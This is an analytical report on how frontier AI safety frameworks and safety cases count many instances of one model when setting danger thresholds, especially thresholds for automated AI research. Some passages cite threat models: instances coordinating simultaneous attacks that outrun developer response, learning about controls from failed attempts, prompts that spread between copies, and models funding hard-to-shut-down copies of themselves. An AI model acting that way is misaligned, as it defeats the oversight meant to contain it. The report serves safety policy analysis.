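# How frontier AI safety frameworks and safety cases account for many instances of one model

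## Instances, deployments and danger thresholds

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, publish safety frameworks, which are policies that commit them to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given level of danger. Most define that level by an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Researchers and developers have also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Both kinds of document tend to refer to "the model" in the singular, but a developer runs thousands of copies of one model at the same time, and a thousand copies can sometimes do what one copy cannot. A danger threshold therefore means something different depending on whether it covers one copy, everything one customer can run, or everything the developer runs, and the wording often doesn't specify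 which.

### One set of weights, many instances

A large language model consists of a network design and a fixed set of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Running the model doesn't change the weights, so a developer can copy them to as many machines as it has. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) explains that operators group requests into batches because a chip has to read the weights from memory whether it serves one request or many. It adds that when more requests arrive than the most efficient batch can hold, sending the extra ones to another copy costs less than enlarging the batch.

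An instance is one running copy of a trained model, with its own context and task. The context is the text available to the model, made up of its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any tools it has used. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper on what in a language model might count as a mind, distinguishes the physical instance (a chip running the model) from the virtual instance (the model as it takes part in one conversation). The number of chips does not give the number of virtual instances, because one chip can process several conversations at once, and successive steps of one conversation can run on chips in New York, Texas and California. "Instance" here means the virtual instance, which is the relevant one for danger thresholds because it carries a task from start to finish.

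In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define an instance in nearly the same way, as a context window together with the user who started it. On their definition, regenerating a chatbot's answer creates a new instance, since the two versions can then diverge. They treat instances as causally independent unless they interact or act on something they share, such as one user's bank account.

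All instances of a model share its weights, and many share an operator's standing instructions. Depending on how the product is built, they may also read and write a common memory, send each other messages, or work towards one goal. In its documentation for Claude Code, a programming tool, Anthropic describes "agent teams" in which one instance leads and assigns work to the others. Those teammates each have their own context, but they can message one another directly and use a shared task list. Anthropic contrasts agent teams with subagents, helper instances that mainly report back to the instance that started them.

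A deployment is all the use of a model that a developer permits in a given setting, inside or outside the company. Internal deployment is use by the developer's own staff and systems, including for AI research. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader term, "macrosystem", which also covers the people and software around the model. Its example is OpenAI's millions of GPT-4 instances, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for narrowing the deployment if something goes wrong.

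### Frameworks, thresholds and safety cases

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties levels of capability or risk to safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had such a policy by December 2025. Most of these policies cover a short list of dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and systems that act or do AI research on their own. The Forum describes the logic as "if-then". If a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm, the developer must judge whether its safeguards are good enough before deploying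 the model or training it further.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) also describes three other kinds. Compute thresholds depend on the amount of computation used in training, risk thresholds limit the probability and size of harm, and outcome-based thresholds depend on whether the model could uniquely enable any of a list of intolerable outcomes. Capability thresholds are the most common, and METR found them in nine of the twelve policies. According to the Forum, this is because ability is easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to harm than computation is. The Forum concedes that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after deployment. The number of instances is one aspect of that use. It can't be determined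 from the model's weights, and a developer can increase it without retraining the model.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Several British industries used the method before anyone applied it to AI. In Clymer and colleagues' version, the developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of deployment stays below a limit, for example 0.1%. The developer describes the whole macrosystem and its setting, lists the outcomes to rule out, and then splits the macrosystem into subsystems small enough to analyse, such as one instance and the software that monitors it. The developer then estimates what each subsystem could do alone and what the subsystems could do together.

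An inability argument is the part of a safety case that claims the system could not cause the harm even if it, or its user, tried. In the method Clymer and colleagues describe, testers playing the attacker list ways of causing the harm. They then design proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the real plan, and train the model to do them as well as it can. If it still fails, they infer that it lacks the ability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example of claiming that a system is safe because it crosses none of a set of capability thresholds, and predicts that such arguments will stop being central as models improve. An inability argument of this form covers only the unit its thresholds are defined for, so if they are defined for one instance, it does not yet establish anything about ten thousand instances.

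### The four units of a threshold

The unit of a threshold is what the threshold is about: one instance, one user or group, the whole deployment, or an outcome in the world. The sentences in the table are invented, and all concern a cyberattack that shuts down a city's water supply.

| Unit | Invented threshold | Effect of running more instances |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One instance | "A single instance, working alone for two days, can shut down a city's water supply." | None. |
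| One user or group | "A person with basic computing skills can use the model to shut down a city's water supply." | Depends on how many instances one person can start. |
| Whole deployment | "All the instances the developer runs could together shut down a city's water supply." | Every instance counts, including those in internal deployment. |
| Outcome | "The model makes it at least 1% likely that an attack will shut down a city's water supply this year." | Instances count, and so do the number of attackers and the quality of the city's defences. |

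A developer might instead write "The model can shut down a city's water supply." That sentence fits any of the first three rows, so two careful readers could agree on all the facts, including the test results, and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

### Three ways in which numbers matter

Repeated attempts are the simplest case. Suppose that one instance has a probability p of succeeding at a dangerous task, and that N instances each try once, independently of one another. Each fails with probability 1 − p. Because the attempts are independent, the probability that all of them fail is the product of N such terms, (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one succeeds is what remains:

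P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Each attempt adds p to the expected number of successes, so that number is Np. For p = 0.01:

| Instances (N) | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes (Np) |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100 | about 63% | 1 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 10 |

The probability of at least one success matters most when one success would be a disaster, such as the release of a pathogen. The expected number of successes is more informative for harms that add up, such as fraud.

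Small tests can miss a danger of this size. A run is one attempt at a test task by a model, or by a fixed group of agents, within a set budget. With p = 0.01, a tester who makes 20 runs will see no success about 82% of the time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day. They also drop the assumption that every attempt has the same chance of producing the harmful behaviour. If query i has probability pᵢ of producing it, the chance of seeing it at least once is one minus the product of the terms (1 − pᵢ), and much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest pᵢ. They estimated those highest values from small samples and extrapolated. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor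 of ten of the true risk. That is useful for planning, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a threshold decision.

The independence assumption needs more care. Copies of one model have the same gaps in knowledge and the same habits, so a target that defeats one copy will tend to defeat the rest. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that when success rates vary from problem to problem, the formula with the average rate gives an upper bound. Suppose the 1% above is an average over many targets: the model never succeeds against nine in ten of them, and succeeds 10% of the time against the others. A hundred attempts on one randomly chosen target then have about a 10% chance of producing a success, where the formula gives 63%, and a thousand attempts do no better. The expected number of successes is still Np, but they bunch on the weak targets. (If each of the hundred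 instances picks its own target at random, the attempts are independent again and the 63% returns.)

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) stresses that shared weights do not by themselves make attempts dependent. Repeated draws from a fixed distribution are independent, and the correlation can come entirely from pooling tasks of different difficulty. Bay and Yearick put the dependence between attempts on the same problem near zero in the data they examined. So for repeated attempts on one target, the formula is roughly right if testers measured p on that target, and too high if p is a benchmark average. But *UpSkill* (2026) notes that identical prompts give nearly identical attempts if the operator has set the model to pick its most likely output nearly every time. It offers a rough correction in which N attempts count as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes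 of two attempts. At ρ = 0.1, a thousand attempts count as about ten. The correction is exact for estimating a success rate from a sample, but the chance of at least one success depends on the whole spread of difficulty, which a single ρ does not capture.

Clymer and colleagues call the formula "naive" for a different reason, which is that it ignores how developers react. Suppose a developer withdraws every instance as soon as it catches one attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is at most P(success) / [P(success) + P(caught)]. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 9% chance of discovery, this upper limit is 10%, however many instances run. They also warn that a system whose failed attempts go unnoticed may learn about the controls and do better next time, which raises the risk again.

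Instances can also divide a task, in which case none of them has to be capable of the whole task. Anthropic reports that its multi-agent research system was asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 and found the answers by splitting up the job, while a single agent failed with slow, sequential searches. In Anthropic's analysis of a web-search test called BrowseComp, the amount of text the model processed explained 80% of the variation in performance. This suggests that much of the gain comes from using more computation, and a single instance given more computation might match some of it. Thresholds are harder to apply when one instance has p = 0 at a task but a team succeeds, because the repeated-attempts formula wrongly gives zero for any N. Output need not grow in proportion to the number of instances, since some steps must wait for others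 and instances can duplicate each other's work.

Coordination adds dangers that depend on many instances acting at once. Clymer and colleagues describe instances that launch attacks simultaneously, leaving the developer no time to react to the first failure. The 10% ceiling in the example above then no longer holds. They also describe instances embedded in hospitals or electricity grids that all stop working at once. Neither scenario requires any single instance to be more capable. Instances can also fail together without planning to, because a malicious prompt that makes one instance misbehave and pass the prompt on can spread to others. Because copies are similar, an attacker gains less from the hundredth attempt on a hard target, but one such prompt may work on every copy.

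### Checking a framework or safety case

Someone who has to read, check or write one of these documents can work through the following steps.

1. Find the unit. Write down what must have the ability, or what must happen, for the model to cross the threshold. If the wording fits more than one unit, record the ambiguity instead of settling it by guesswork.
2. Check the tests. The system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, should show how many instances worked on each run, what they shared and how large their budget was. A result for one instance is direct evidence only about a threshold with that unit.
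3. Check the safety case. Look for the point at which a claim about one instance turns into a claim about the deployment, and for the argument that connects them.
4. Compare with what ran. Set the assumed number of instances, and the assumed contact between them, against actual use; the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 is a public case.
5. State the number. Give the number of concurrent instances (those running at the same moment), the date, and whether the figure is a measurement, a limit the developer enforces or an estimate from its computing power.

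## Reading thresholds phrased as replacing human researchers

Replacement thresholds define a dangerous level of AI research ability by comparison with human staff. A model crosses one when it can do the work of a new researcher, a team or a whole research department. Developers watch for this ability because it could make other dangers arrive sooner. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that automated AI research could speed up progress so much that every other threat on its list develops very quickly.

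These thresholds usually describe the people in some detail, such as their seniority, their employer and how many there are, but refer to the AI that would do their work only as "the model" or "AI systems". The reader has to work out how many instances that phrase can include. The number of people doesn't determine this, because several instances can share one person's job.

### A test case: twenty instances for one researcher

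An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model's instances make mistakes they don't notice. An instance working alone on a research project builds on its own errors, and its results are worthless within a few days, so letting it run longer doesn't help. Twenty instances working together do better because some write code and run experiments while others try to reproduce the results from scratch and reject any they can't reproduce. The group can do the job of any one researcher or research engineer at the developer as well as that person, but no better or faster.

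Some of the wordings depend on further facts, so suppose also that:

- groups can cooperate as colleagues do, so that ten groups can do the work of a team of ten;
- a group costs three times as much as the person whose job it can do;
- the developer has enough chips to run one group for every researcher it employs, and has given each of them a group to work with.

The repeated-attempts formula doesn't help with a group like this, so whether the group counts depends on the wording of the threshold. "Undecided" below means the wording supports both answers.

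### One researcher's job

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The upper level concerned the rate of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) defined the lower level as the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. A model that reached the lower level needed enough security to stop non-state attackers from stealing its weights. Anthropic also had to write a case identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

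The threshold describes the person carefully. "Entry-level" sets the seniority, "remote-only" excludes work that requires being in the building, and "fully" excludes a model that does most of the job but needs a human for the rest. The threshold describes the AI only with the word "ability", and doesn't specify a number of instances or a limit on cost.

The model in the test case falls short of the threshold if the unit is one instance, but crosses it if any arrangement of instances counts. Some evidence in the policy supports the second reading. Anthropic committed to checking that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in "widely accessible post-training enhancements", meaning improvements that others could add after training. A program that runs twenty instances and makes them check one another is arguably such an enhancement, since anyone with access to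 the model could write one.

The policy's practical test was weak evidence that the threshold applied to single instances. Anthropic would treat the threshold as out of reach if a model could not perform a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and it is natural to give a task of that length to a single instance. In the test case, however, errors take days to ruin a project, so a single instance might well pass. Anthropic would then have had to begin testing for the full threshold, and would again have faced the question of whether it applied to one instance or many. It is undecided whether the test case meets the threshold, though the arguments that it does are somewhat better.

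The threshold doesn't mention cost, so if any arrangement counts, a million instances that together do one junior researcher's job would cross it, even though nobody would pay for them and they would hardly speed up research. Anthropic considered large numbers of copies elsewhere in the same document, but not in the research threshold. It explained the software test partly by the danger that models might earn money and spend it on running copies of themselves in large operations that are hard to shut down.

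### A team or the whole research staff

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the reference to a junior researcher. It describes AI systems that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers". But its working test measured only the rate of progress, so a model could in principle have replaced a team without meeting it.

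By version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, Anthropic had made replacement enough by itself to cross the threshold. A model meets this condition if Anthropic determines that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" and do so "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". A dramatic acceleration of AI progress is also sufficient.

A threshold about replacing a whole staff leaves fewer possible units than one about replacing a single person. A single instance would have to be fast enough to handle every researcher's projects, which can't be what Anthropic had in mind. The policy also refers to "our models" in the plural, so different models may share the work. The most natural unit is therefore everything that Anthropic could run internally within the cost limit. The threshold can be crossed without anyone losing a job, because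 it concerns what the models would be able to do.

On this reading, the model in the test case crosses the threshold. Its groups can do each job and can cooperate, and they cost three times as much as the staff, which is within the factor of five. But the policy doesn't specify whether Anthropic must have enough chips to replace everyone at once or only be able to afford it in principle. It also leaves unclear whether "fully" allows a few people to stay on and choose the research directions. On a strict reading, a set of models that could replace 95% of the staff would not cross the threshold, though it might be almost as dangerous as one that could replace them all.

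The policy does mention scale in its rule on risk reports, which must cover any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". That rule depends on how Anthropic is using the model, so the number of instances is relevant, although the policy gives no figure for "large-scale".

Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model reaches the automation level for machine-learning research if it could take over all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to make AI more capable, and if its "all-inclusive costs" would be "approximately comparable" to the team's. "Any team" can mean every team or at least one. "Every team" is the more natural reading, as in "she can beat any player in the club", and it sets a much higher threshold. If replacing one person takes twenty instances, replacing a team of ten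 would take 200, and replacing every such team at Google would take twenty times their combined headcount.

Several passages suggest that a group of instances should count. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds for "models or systems", and it tries to equip a model with appropriate supporting software before testing it. The company expects the effect described in the neighbouring threshold on acceleration to come more from systems of models built into workflows than from a model alone. It also accepts its own experience of speeding up research as evidence, because it doesn't expect other groups to put much more effort into machine-learning research than it does. That evidence comes from however many instances Google is running.

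The model in the test case does not cross the threshold. It meets the ability condition but not the cost condition, because three times the price is not "approximately comparable". If the price of running it fell to a third, it would cross the threshold on either reading of "any team", with no change to its weights.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April 2026, has replaced version 3.0. In a note on the change, Google DeepMind (2025) describes an additional type of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for certain domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, reports that the revision merges the domain for machine-learning research with the one for misaligned models. Machine-learning research had been a separate domain since the first version of May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety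 Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The verdict above applies only to version 3.0, so judging a model under the current framework requires using the wording of version 3.1 and checking whether it contains "any team" and the cost clause.

### An assistant for everyone and a superhuman agent

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. The 2025 revision separated self-improvement from "Model Autonomy", a broader category in the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023).

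A model reaches the High level when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' situation in 2024. This is only loosely a replacement threshold, because the model assists researchers instead of replacing them, but it still measures impact in terms of human work. Because the threshold refers to "every" researcher, it applies to the whole internal deployment. If one assistant takes twenty instances and a company has 1,000 researchers (an invented figure), the company needs 20,000 concurrent instances when all the researchers are working. If it then doubles its research staff without buying more chips, the same model could drop below the level.

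The word "impact" is also a problem, because a model's impact depends on how the company uses it. If OpenAI gave groups of instances to only fifty of its researchers, the total effect would probably be much smaller, and a literal reader could conclude that the model had not reached High. The company could then stay under the threshold by rationing access. The framework gives some grounds for rejecting this reading, since OpenAI says that its thresholds describe what a system "might be able to" do. In the test case, every researcher already has a group, so the model reaches High on either reading. The threshold has no cost clause, so cost is irrelevant.

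The Critical level concerns a model capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. The threshold is either "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI calls the leading indicator, or a large and sustained speed-up in progress. The High level requires stronger security controls, while at Critical OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

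An "agent" could mean one instance or a group of instances that works as one. OpenAI applies its framework to "any agentic system" that substantially advances the frontier of capability, and it tests models with the best supporting software available, which supports the group reading. The comparison with a single scientist supports the single-instance reading. In the test case, the threshold is not met on either reading, because the group only equals a human researcher. If the same twenty instances together outperformed every scientist in the field, whether OpenAI had to stop development would depend on the reading, so the verdict would be undecided.

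This wording has a more serious weakness when the numbers are large. Ten thousand groups, each no better than a good researcher, could do more research than the company's whole staff. The company could then fairly be described as having "fully automated AI research" even though it had no superhuman agent. OpenAI's other indicator would detect the resulting speed-up only after it had happened and looked sustainable for several months. The leading indicator therefore gives no early warning if the danger comes from many workers of ordinary ability.

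### The status of OpenAI's rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. It said it needed a broader approach that would cover safeguards during training as well as deployment. Constantin (2026), reporting for the news site The Next Web in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this a rewrite, which is a stronger word than OpenAI's. OpenAI's announcement does not address the self-improvement thresholds.

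The new version does not appear to have come out by mid-November 2026. In May, before the announcement, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document about legal requirements, which left the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it judged in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In the 2025 text, the company had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level.

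OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes new procedures, including safety cases and a safety review between stages of development. It also reports that OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack its own containment systems, so the company already treats a group of instances as the attacker when it tests containment. Until OpenAI publishes a revised framework, the April 2025 wording applies, and it leaves "agent" undefined.

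### Other developers

Of the frameworks that four other large developers published in 2025, only Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework has a replacement threshold. It describes AI that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. The threshold includes neither a number of instances nor a cost limit, so it leaves the test case undecided, as Anthropic's 2025 wording does. Microsoft's framework covers AI research under advanced autonomy, which it defines by the expert-level tasks a model can complete alone, without reference to the staff it could replace. Meta's and xAI's frameworks have no threshold for automated AI research. All four companies may have revised these texts since.

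### The verdicts compared

| Threshold | People in the comparison | Unit | Test case |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | One entry-level researcher | Not stated | Undecided |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | The entire research staff | Whole internal deployment, within a cost limit | Met |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | Any team | Probably a group or the whole deployment, within a cost limit | Not met, because of cost |
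| OpenAI, High (2025) | One assistant for every researcher | Whole internal deployment | Met |
| OpenAI, Critical, first condition (2025) | One superhuman scientist | One instance or one group | Not met, because the group only equals a person |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is missing from the table because its working test did not depend on replacement.

Small changes to the facts would affect these verdicts differently. With fewer chips, the model might no longer reach OpenAI's High level, but Anthropic's verdict would probably stay the same because its condition concerns cost, not capacity. With cheaper chips, the model would cross Google DeepMind's threshold. If one instance could do the job alone, Anthropic's 2025 wording would no longer be ambiguous. It's therefore unsafe to infer from one developer's decision whether a similar model elsewhere has crossed a threshold that sounds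 the same.

### How a cost clause limits the number of instances

A cost clause restricts how many instances can stand in for a person without stating a number. Let H be the yearly cost of one researcher and c the yearly cost of running one instance without a break. If N instances do the researcher's job, they cost Nc. Anthropic's clause, read as a limit of five times the cost of the staff, requires

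Nc ≤ 5H, which means N ≤ 5H/c.

Google DeepMind's requirement of "approximately comparable" costs limits N to roughly H/c. In the test case, twenty instances cost 3H, so c is 0.15H. Anthropic's limit is then 33 instances per researcher, and Google DeepMind's is about seven. The two verdicts differ because a group of twenty falls between these limits.

These limits depend on prices, and both double if c halves. That is reasonable up to a point, since cheap replacements are more dangerous than expensive ones, but it means that a model can cross the threshold without changing. Anthropic has a regular occasion to notice this, because it publishes a risk report every three to six months and discusses in each one whether it has crossed its thresholds. Under version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind reassesses an existing model when a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially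 better, and a fall in price meets neither condition.

The clause also limits the amount of running time, and the number of concurrent instances only indirectly. Twenty instances working for thirty days use 600 instance-days, and so do 600 instances working for one day. If a developer could divide the work that finely, which it often can't, both would cost the same. More generally, if the instances finish the work s times faster than the researcher would, they need to run for only 1/s of the time, and Anthropic's limit becomes

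N ≤ 5sH/c.

At the test case's prices, 333 concurrent instances per researcher working at ten times the speed would satisfy the clause. A document that reports only "within a factor of 5" could therefore describe either a small group of instances working at human speed or a very large group working much faster.

Sometimes a developer would be willing to exceed the cost limit. Suppose a company could finish a year's research in a month by spending twenty times what its staff would cost for the same work. Its models wouldn't meet either cost clause, because replacing people this way isn't economical. But a company in a close race with a competitor might pay anyway, and so might a government. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have separate conditions about the rate of progress that could catch this case, so the cost clause does less harm in their frameworks than it would alone. Still, a result of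 "not met" on cost shows only that replacement is expensive, and the developer may be able and willing to do it anyway.

A developer that owns its chips can calculate the cost of an instance from electricity alone, from electricity plus a share of the chips' purchase price, or from what customers would have paid to use the chips. The results can differ several times over, which is enough to change whether a model meets a threshold when the cost limit is a factor of five. Google DeepMind's word "all-inclusive" rules out counting electricity alone, while Anthropic's "competitive costs" leaves the method open. Neither phrase makes clear whether the cost includes the computing power used for experiments. That could matter a great deal, because human researchers also use computing power for experiments, and a faster group of instances would use it faster.

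### The case for leaving the number out

There is a reasonable argument that a replacement threshold should not specify a number of instances. Automated research is dangerous because of the research that gets done, however many instances do it. A threshold based on a job description reflects this, and a developer can test it by giving the AI the job. A number would go out of date quickly, because ten thousand instances of one model may do less than a hundred of its successor. A developer could also stay below a fixed limit by running one instance fewer. Instances are hard to count too, since one may start dozens of helpers that finish within minutes.

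Testers can show that a model has crossed a threshold using only a job description, but to rule a threshold out, they also need to state how many instances they tried. If twenty instances do a researcher's job, the model has crossed the threshold, and the threshold doesn't need to specify a number. But if one instance fails, the developer has learned nothing about twenty, and if twenty fail, it has learned little about two hundred. Developers have mostly wanted these tests to rule thresholds out, because that lets them keep using their existing safeguards.

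These thresholds have also been hard to test in practice. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that one of its models had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The threshold for replacing a whole research staff is even harder to test, because a developer cannot try out such a replacement before deciding whether the model is safe to use. It has to extrapolate from smaller trials and make assumptions about how groups combine. According to the changelog for version 3.4, the automated research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

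Because Anthropic's entry-level wording contained no price, price changes didn't affect it, but it also put no limit on how many instances could count. The wordings with a cost clause do have a limit, which shifts whenever prices change. No replacement threshold in the table has a limit that doesn't depend on prices, and it's hard to see how one could without stating a number.

The objections to a fixed number of instances still hold, and a drafter can meet most of them by keeping the job description and stating which arrangements count. A threshold might read: "The model crosses this threshold if any arrangement of instances that we could run on our own computing power, at up to five times the cost of the staff, could do their work." This wording applies to the whole deployment and contains no figure that will go out of date, and the model in the test case would cross the threshold. The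 number of instances then belongs in the system card or risk report. If the developer finds that the model has not crossed the threshold, it should report the largest group of instances that testers tried, how long they let the group run, and the price per instance on the day of the assessment.

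## Reading thresholds phrased as a rate of AI progress

A rate-of-progress threshold limits how much AI may speed up AI development. It applies to the combined effect of all instances. If a developer starts a thousand more instances, the rate of progress rises if they find better training methods, but not if they only repeat each other's work. The threshold doesn't have to specify a number of instances, and nobody has to decide whether twenty instances working as a group are one worker or twenty.

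In the test case of twenty instances per researcher, the developer has in effect doubled its research staff. That was enough to meet Anthropic's replacement condition, but it would probably not double the rate of progress, because researchers also need chips for experiments. With ten such groups per researcher, the rate might double, even though the weights would be the same.

Testers can't check this kind of threshold directly before a model's release, as they can with a dangerous task, because they would have to observe a year of progress. The developer has to measure the speed-up afterwards or forecast it. A forecast makes the number of instances matter again, because the developer must assume how many it will run and how much they will speed up progress.

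### Anthropic's doubling test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set its upper level for AI research at "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling means growth in the computing power used for training, multiplied by gains in how efficiently developers use it. The policy put average growth between 2018 and 2024 at about 35-fold a year. A model would reach the level if Anthropic observed or projected two years of such growth in one year, or roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35). The figure referred to the world's most capable model, so the level as written extended beyond Anthropic's own deployment.

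Doubling the rate means squaring the yearly growth factor, because growth compounds. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. A developer that doubles its rate fits two normal years of growth into one, so its effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

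The example implies a demanding standard for AI research assistance. If AI speeds up only efficiency gains, it has to triple their rate to double the overall rate of progress. Computing power still triples in the year, so efficiency has to improve 27-fold for the total to reach 81-fold. That is three normal years of efficiency gains (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

Anthropic has revised the test twice since its February 2026 rewrite. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and Anthropic said in April that readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that the test refers to the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, and replaced the fixed historical period with a comparison to the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Anthropic called the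 revision mostly a clarification, but acknowledged some substantive changes in the changelog.

The difference between productivity and progress is large in practice. In November 2026, METR published an 11-week investigation of AI research at Anthropic. As The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated that benchmark scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The staff figure comes from informal polls and interviews and may well be too high, but even a much lower figure would have crossed a threshold of doubled productivity.

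### When AI only offsets a slowdown

The July 2026 revision, version 3.4, dealt with a case that the April wording had left open. Suppose that AI progress is slowing for other reasons, such as a chip shortage, and that help from AI exactly makes up the loss. Effective compute would grow 3-fold this year without that help, but grows 9-fold with it, the same as in previous years. Growing 9-fold is equivalent to growing 3-fold twice, so AI has doubled the rate of progress from what it would have been otherwise, even though the trend shows no acceleration.

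Under the April wording, this model probably crosses the threshold. Anthropic decided in July that it should not. It reasoned that the threshold should capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems at a growing pace, and that if other factors keep offsetting AI's contribution, the trend is more likely to continue than to accelerate. Anthropic therefore added another baseline, under which progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has observed without significant AI help, over at least three model generations. Continuing the trend must now seem "likely" to bring even greater acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it "could".

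This reasoning is sound if the slowdown lasts. If a chip shortage causes the slowdown and then ends, growth without AI returns to 9-fold, and growth with AI could jump to between 27-fold and 81-fold. The instances that had been hiding the slowdown would then cause a sudden acceleration. Anthropic's test includes expected as well as observed progress, so the company can still act in time, but only if its forecasters predict the end of the shortage. A risk report that concludes "not crossed" for this reason should give both comparisons, so readers can see how much of the current rate depends on AI.

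The added baseline can also raise the threshold. If a developer's progress speeds up from 9-fold to 27-fold a year for reasons unrelated to AI, and stays there for three generations, the new rate becomes the baseline. Doubling it takes 729-fold growth a year (27 × 27), instead of the 81-fold needed before. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that lists a bot as co-author, Anthropic attributed its 2025 speed-up mainly to factors other than AI in its August 2026 risk report, but called AI a key factor in the speed-up's continuation. Where Anthropic sets the boundary between those periods affects how much progress it can make before the threshold applies.

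### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The second condition in OpenAI's Critical level is much higher. A model meets it by causing a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. It must do so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the example of a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. By Anthropic's arithmetic, five times the normal rate would turn 9-fold yearly growth into 9⁵-fold, or about 59,000-fold.

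In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the acceleration level covers AI that people have used to speed up AI development, making progress substantially faster than historical rates. It doesn't specify a multiple or a period for the comparison. The wording may differ in the current version, 3.1.

Three hypothetical cases show how these wordings differ. In each, a developer makes the world's most capable model, and the developer's effective compute grew 9-fold a year until AI began to help.

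- In the slowdown case, growth would have fallen to 3-fold, but AI keeps it at 9-fold.
- In the AI case, growth would have stayed at 9-fold, but AI raises it to 81-fold.
- In the compute case, growth reaches 81-fold because the developer buys far more chips for training, and AI adds nothing.

| Threshold | Slowdown case | AI case | Compute case |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Not met | Met | Undecided |
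| Anthropic, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Probably met | Met | Not met |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Not met | Met, if further acceleration seems likely | Not met |
| OpenAI, Critical, second condition (2025) | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | Not met | Probably met | Not met |

Anthropic's 2025 wording leaves the compute case undecided because the level was about an ability to "cause" acceleration, while the arithmetic counted growth from any source. The later versions fix this by requiring that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. This makes the threshold harder to apply, since someone now has to work out what caused the speed-up.

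### Separating instances from staff, compute and ideas

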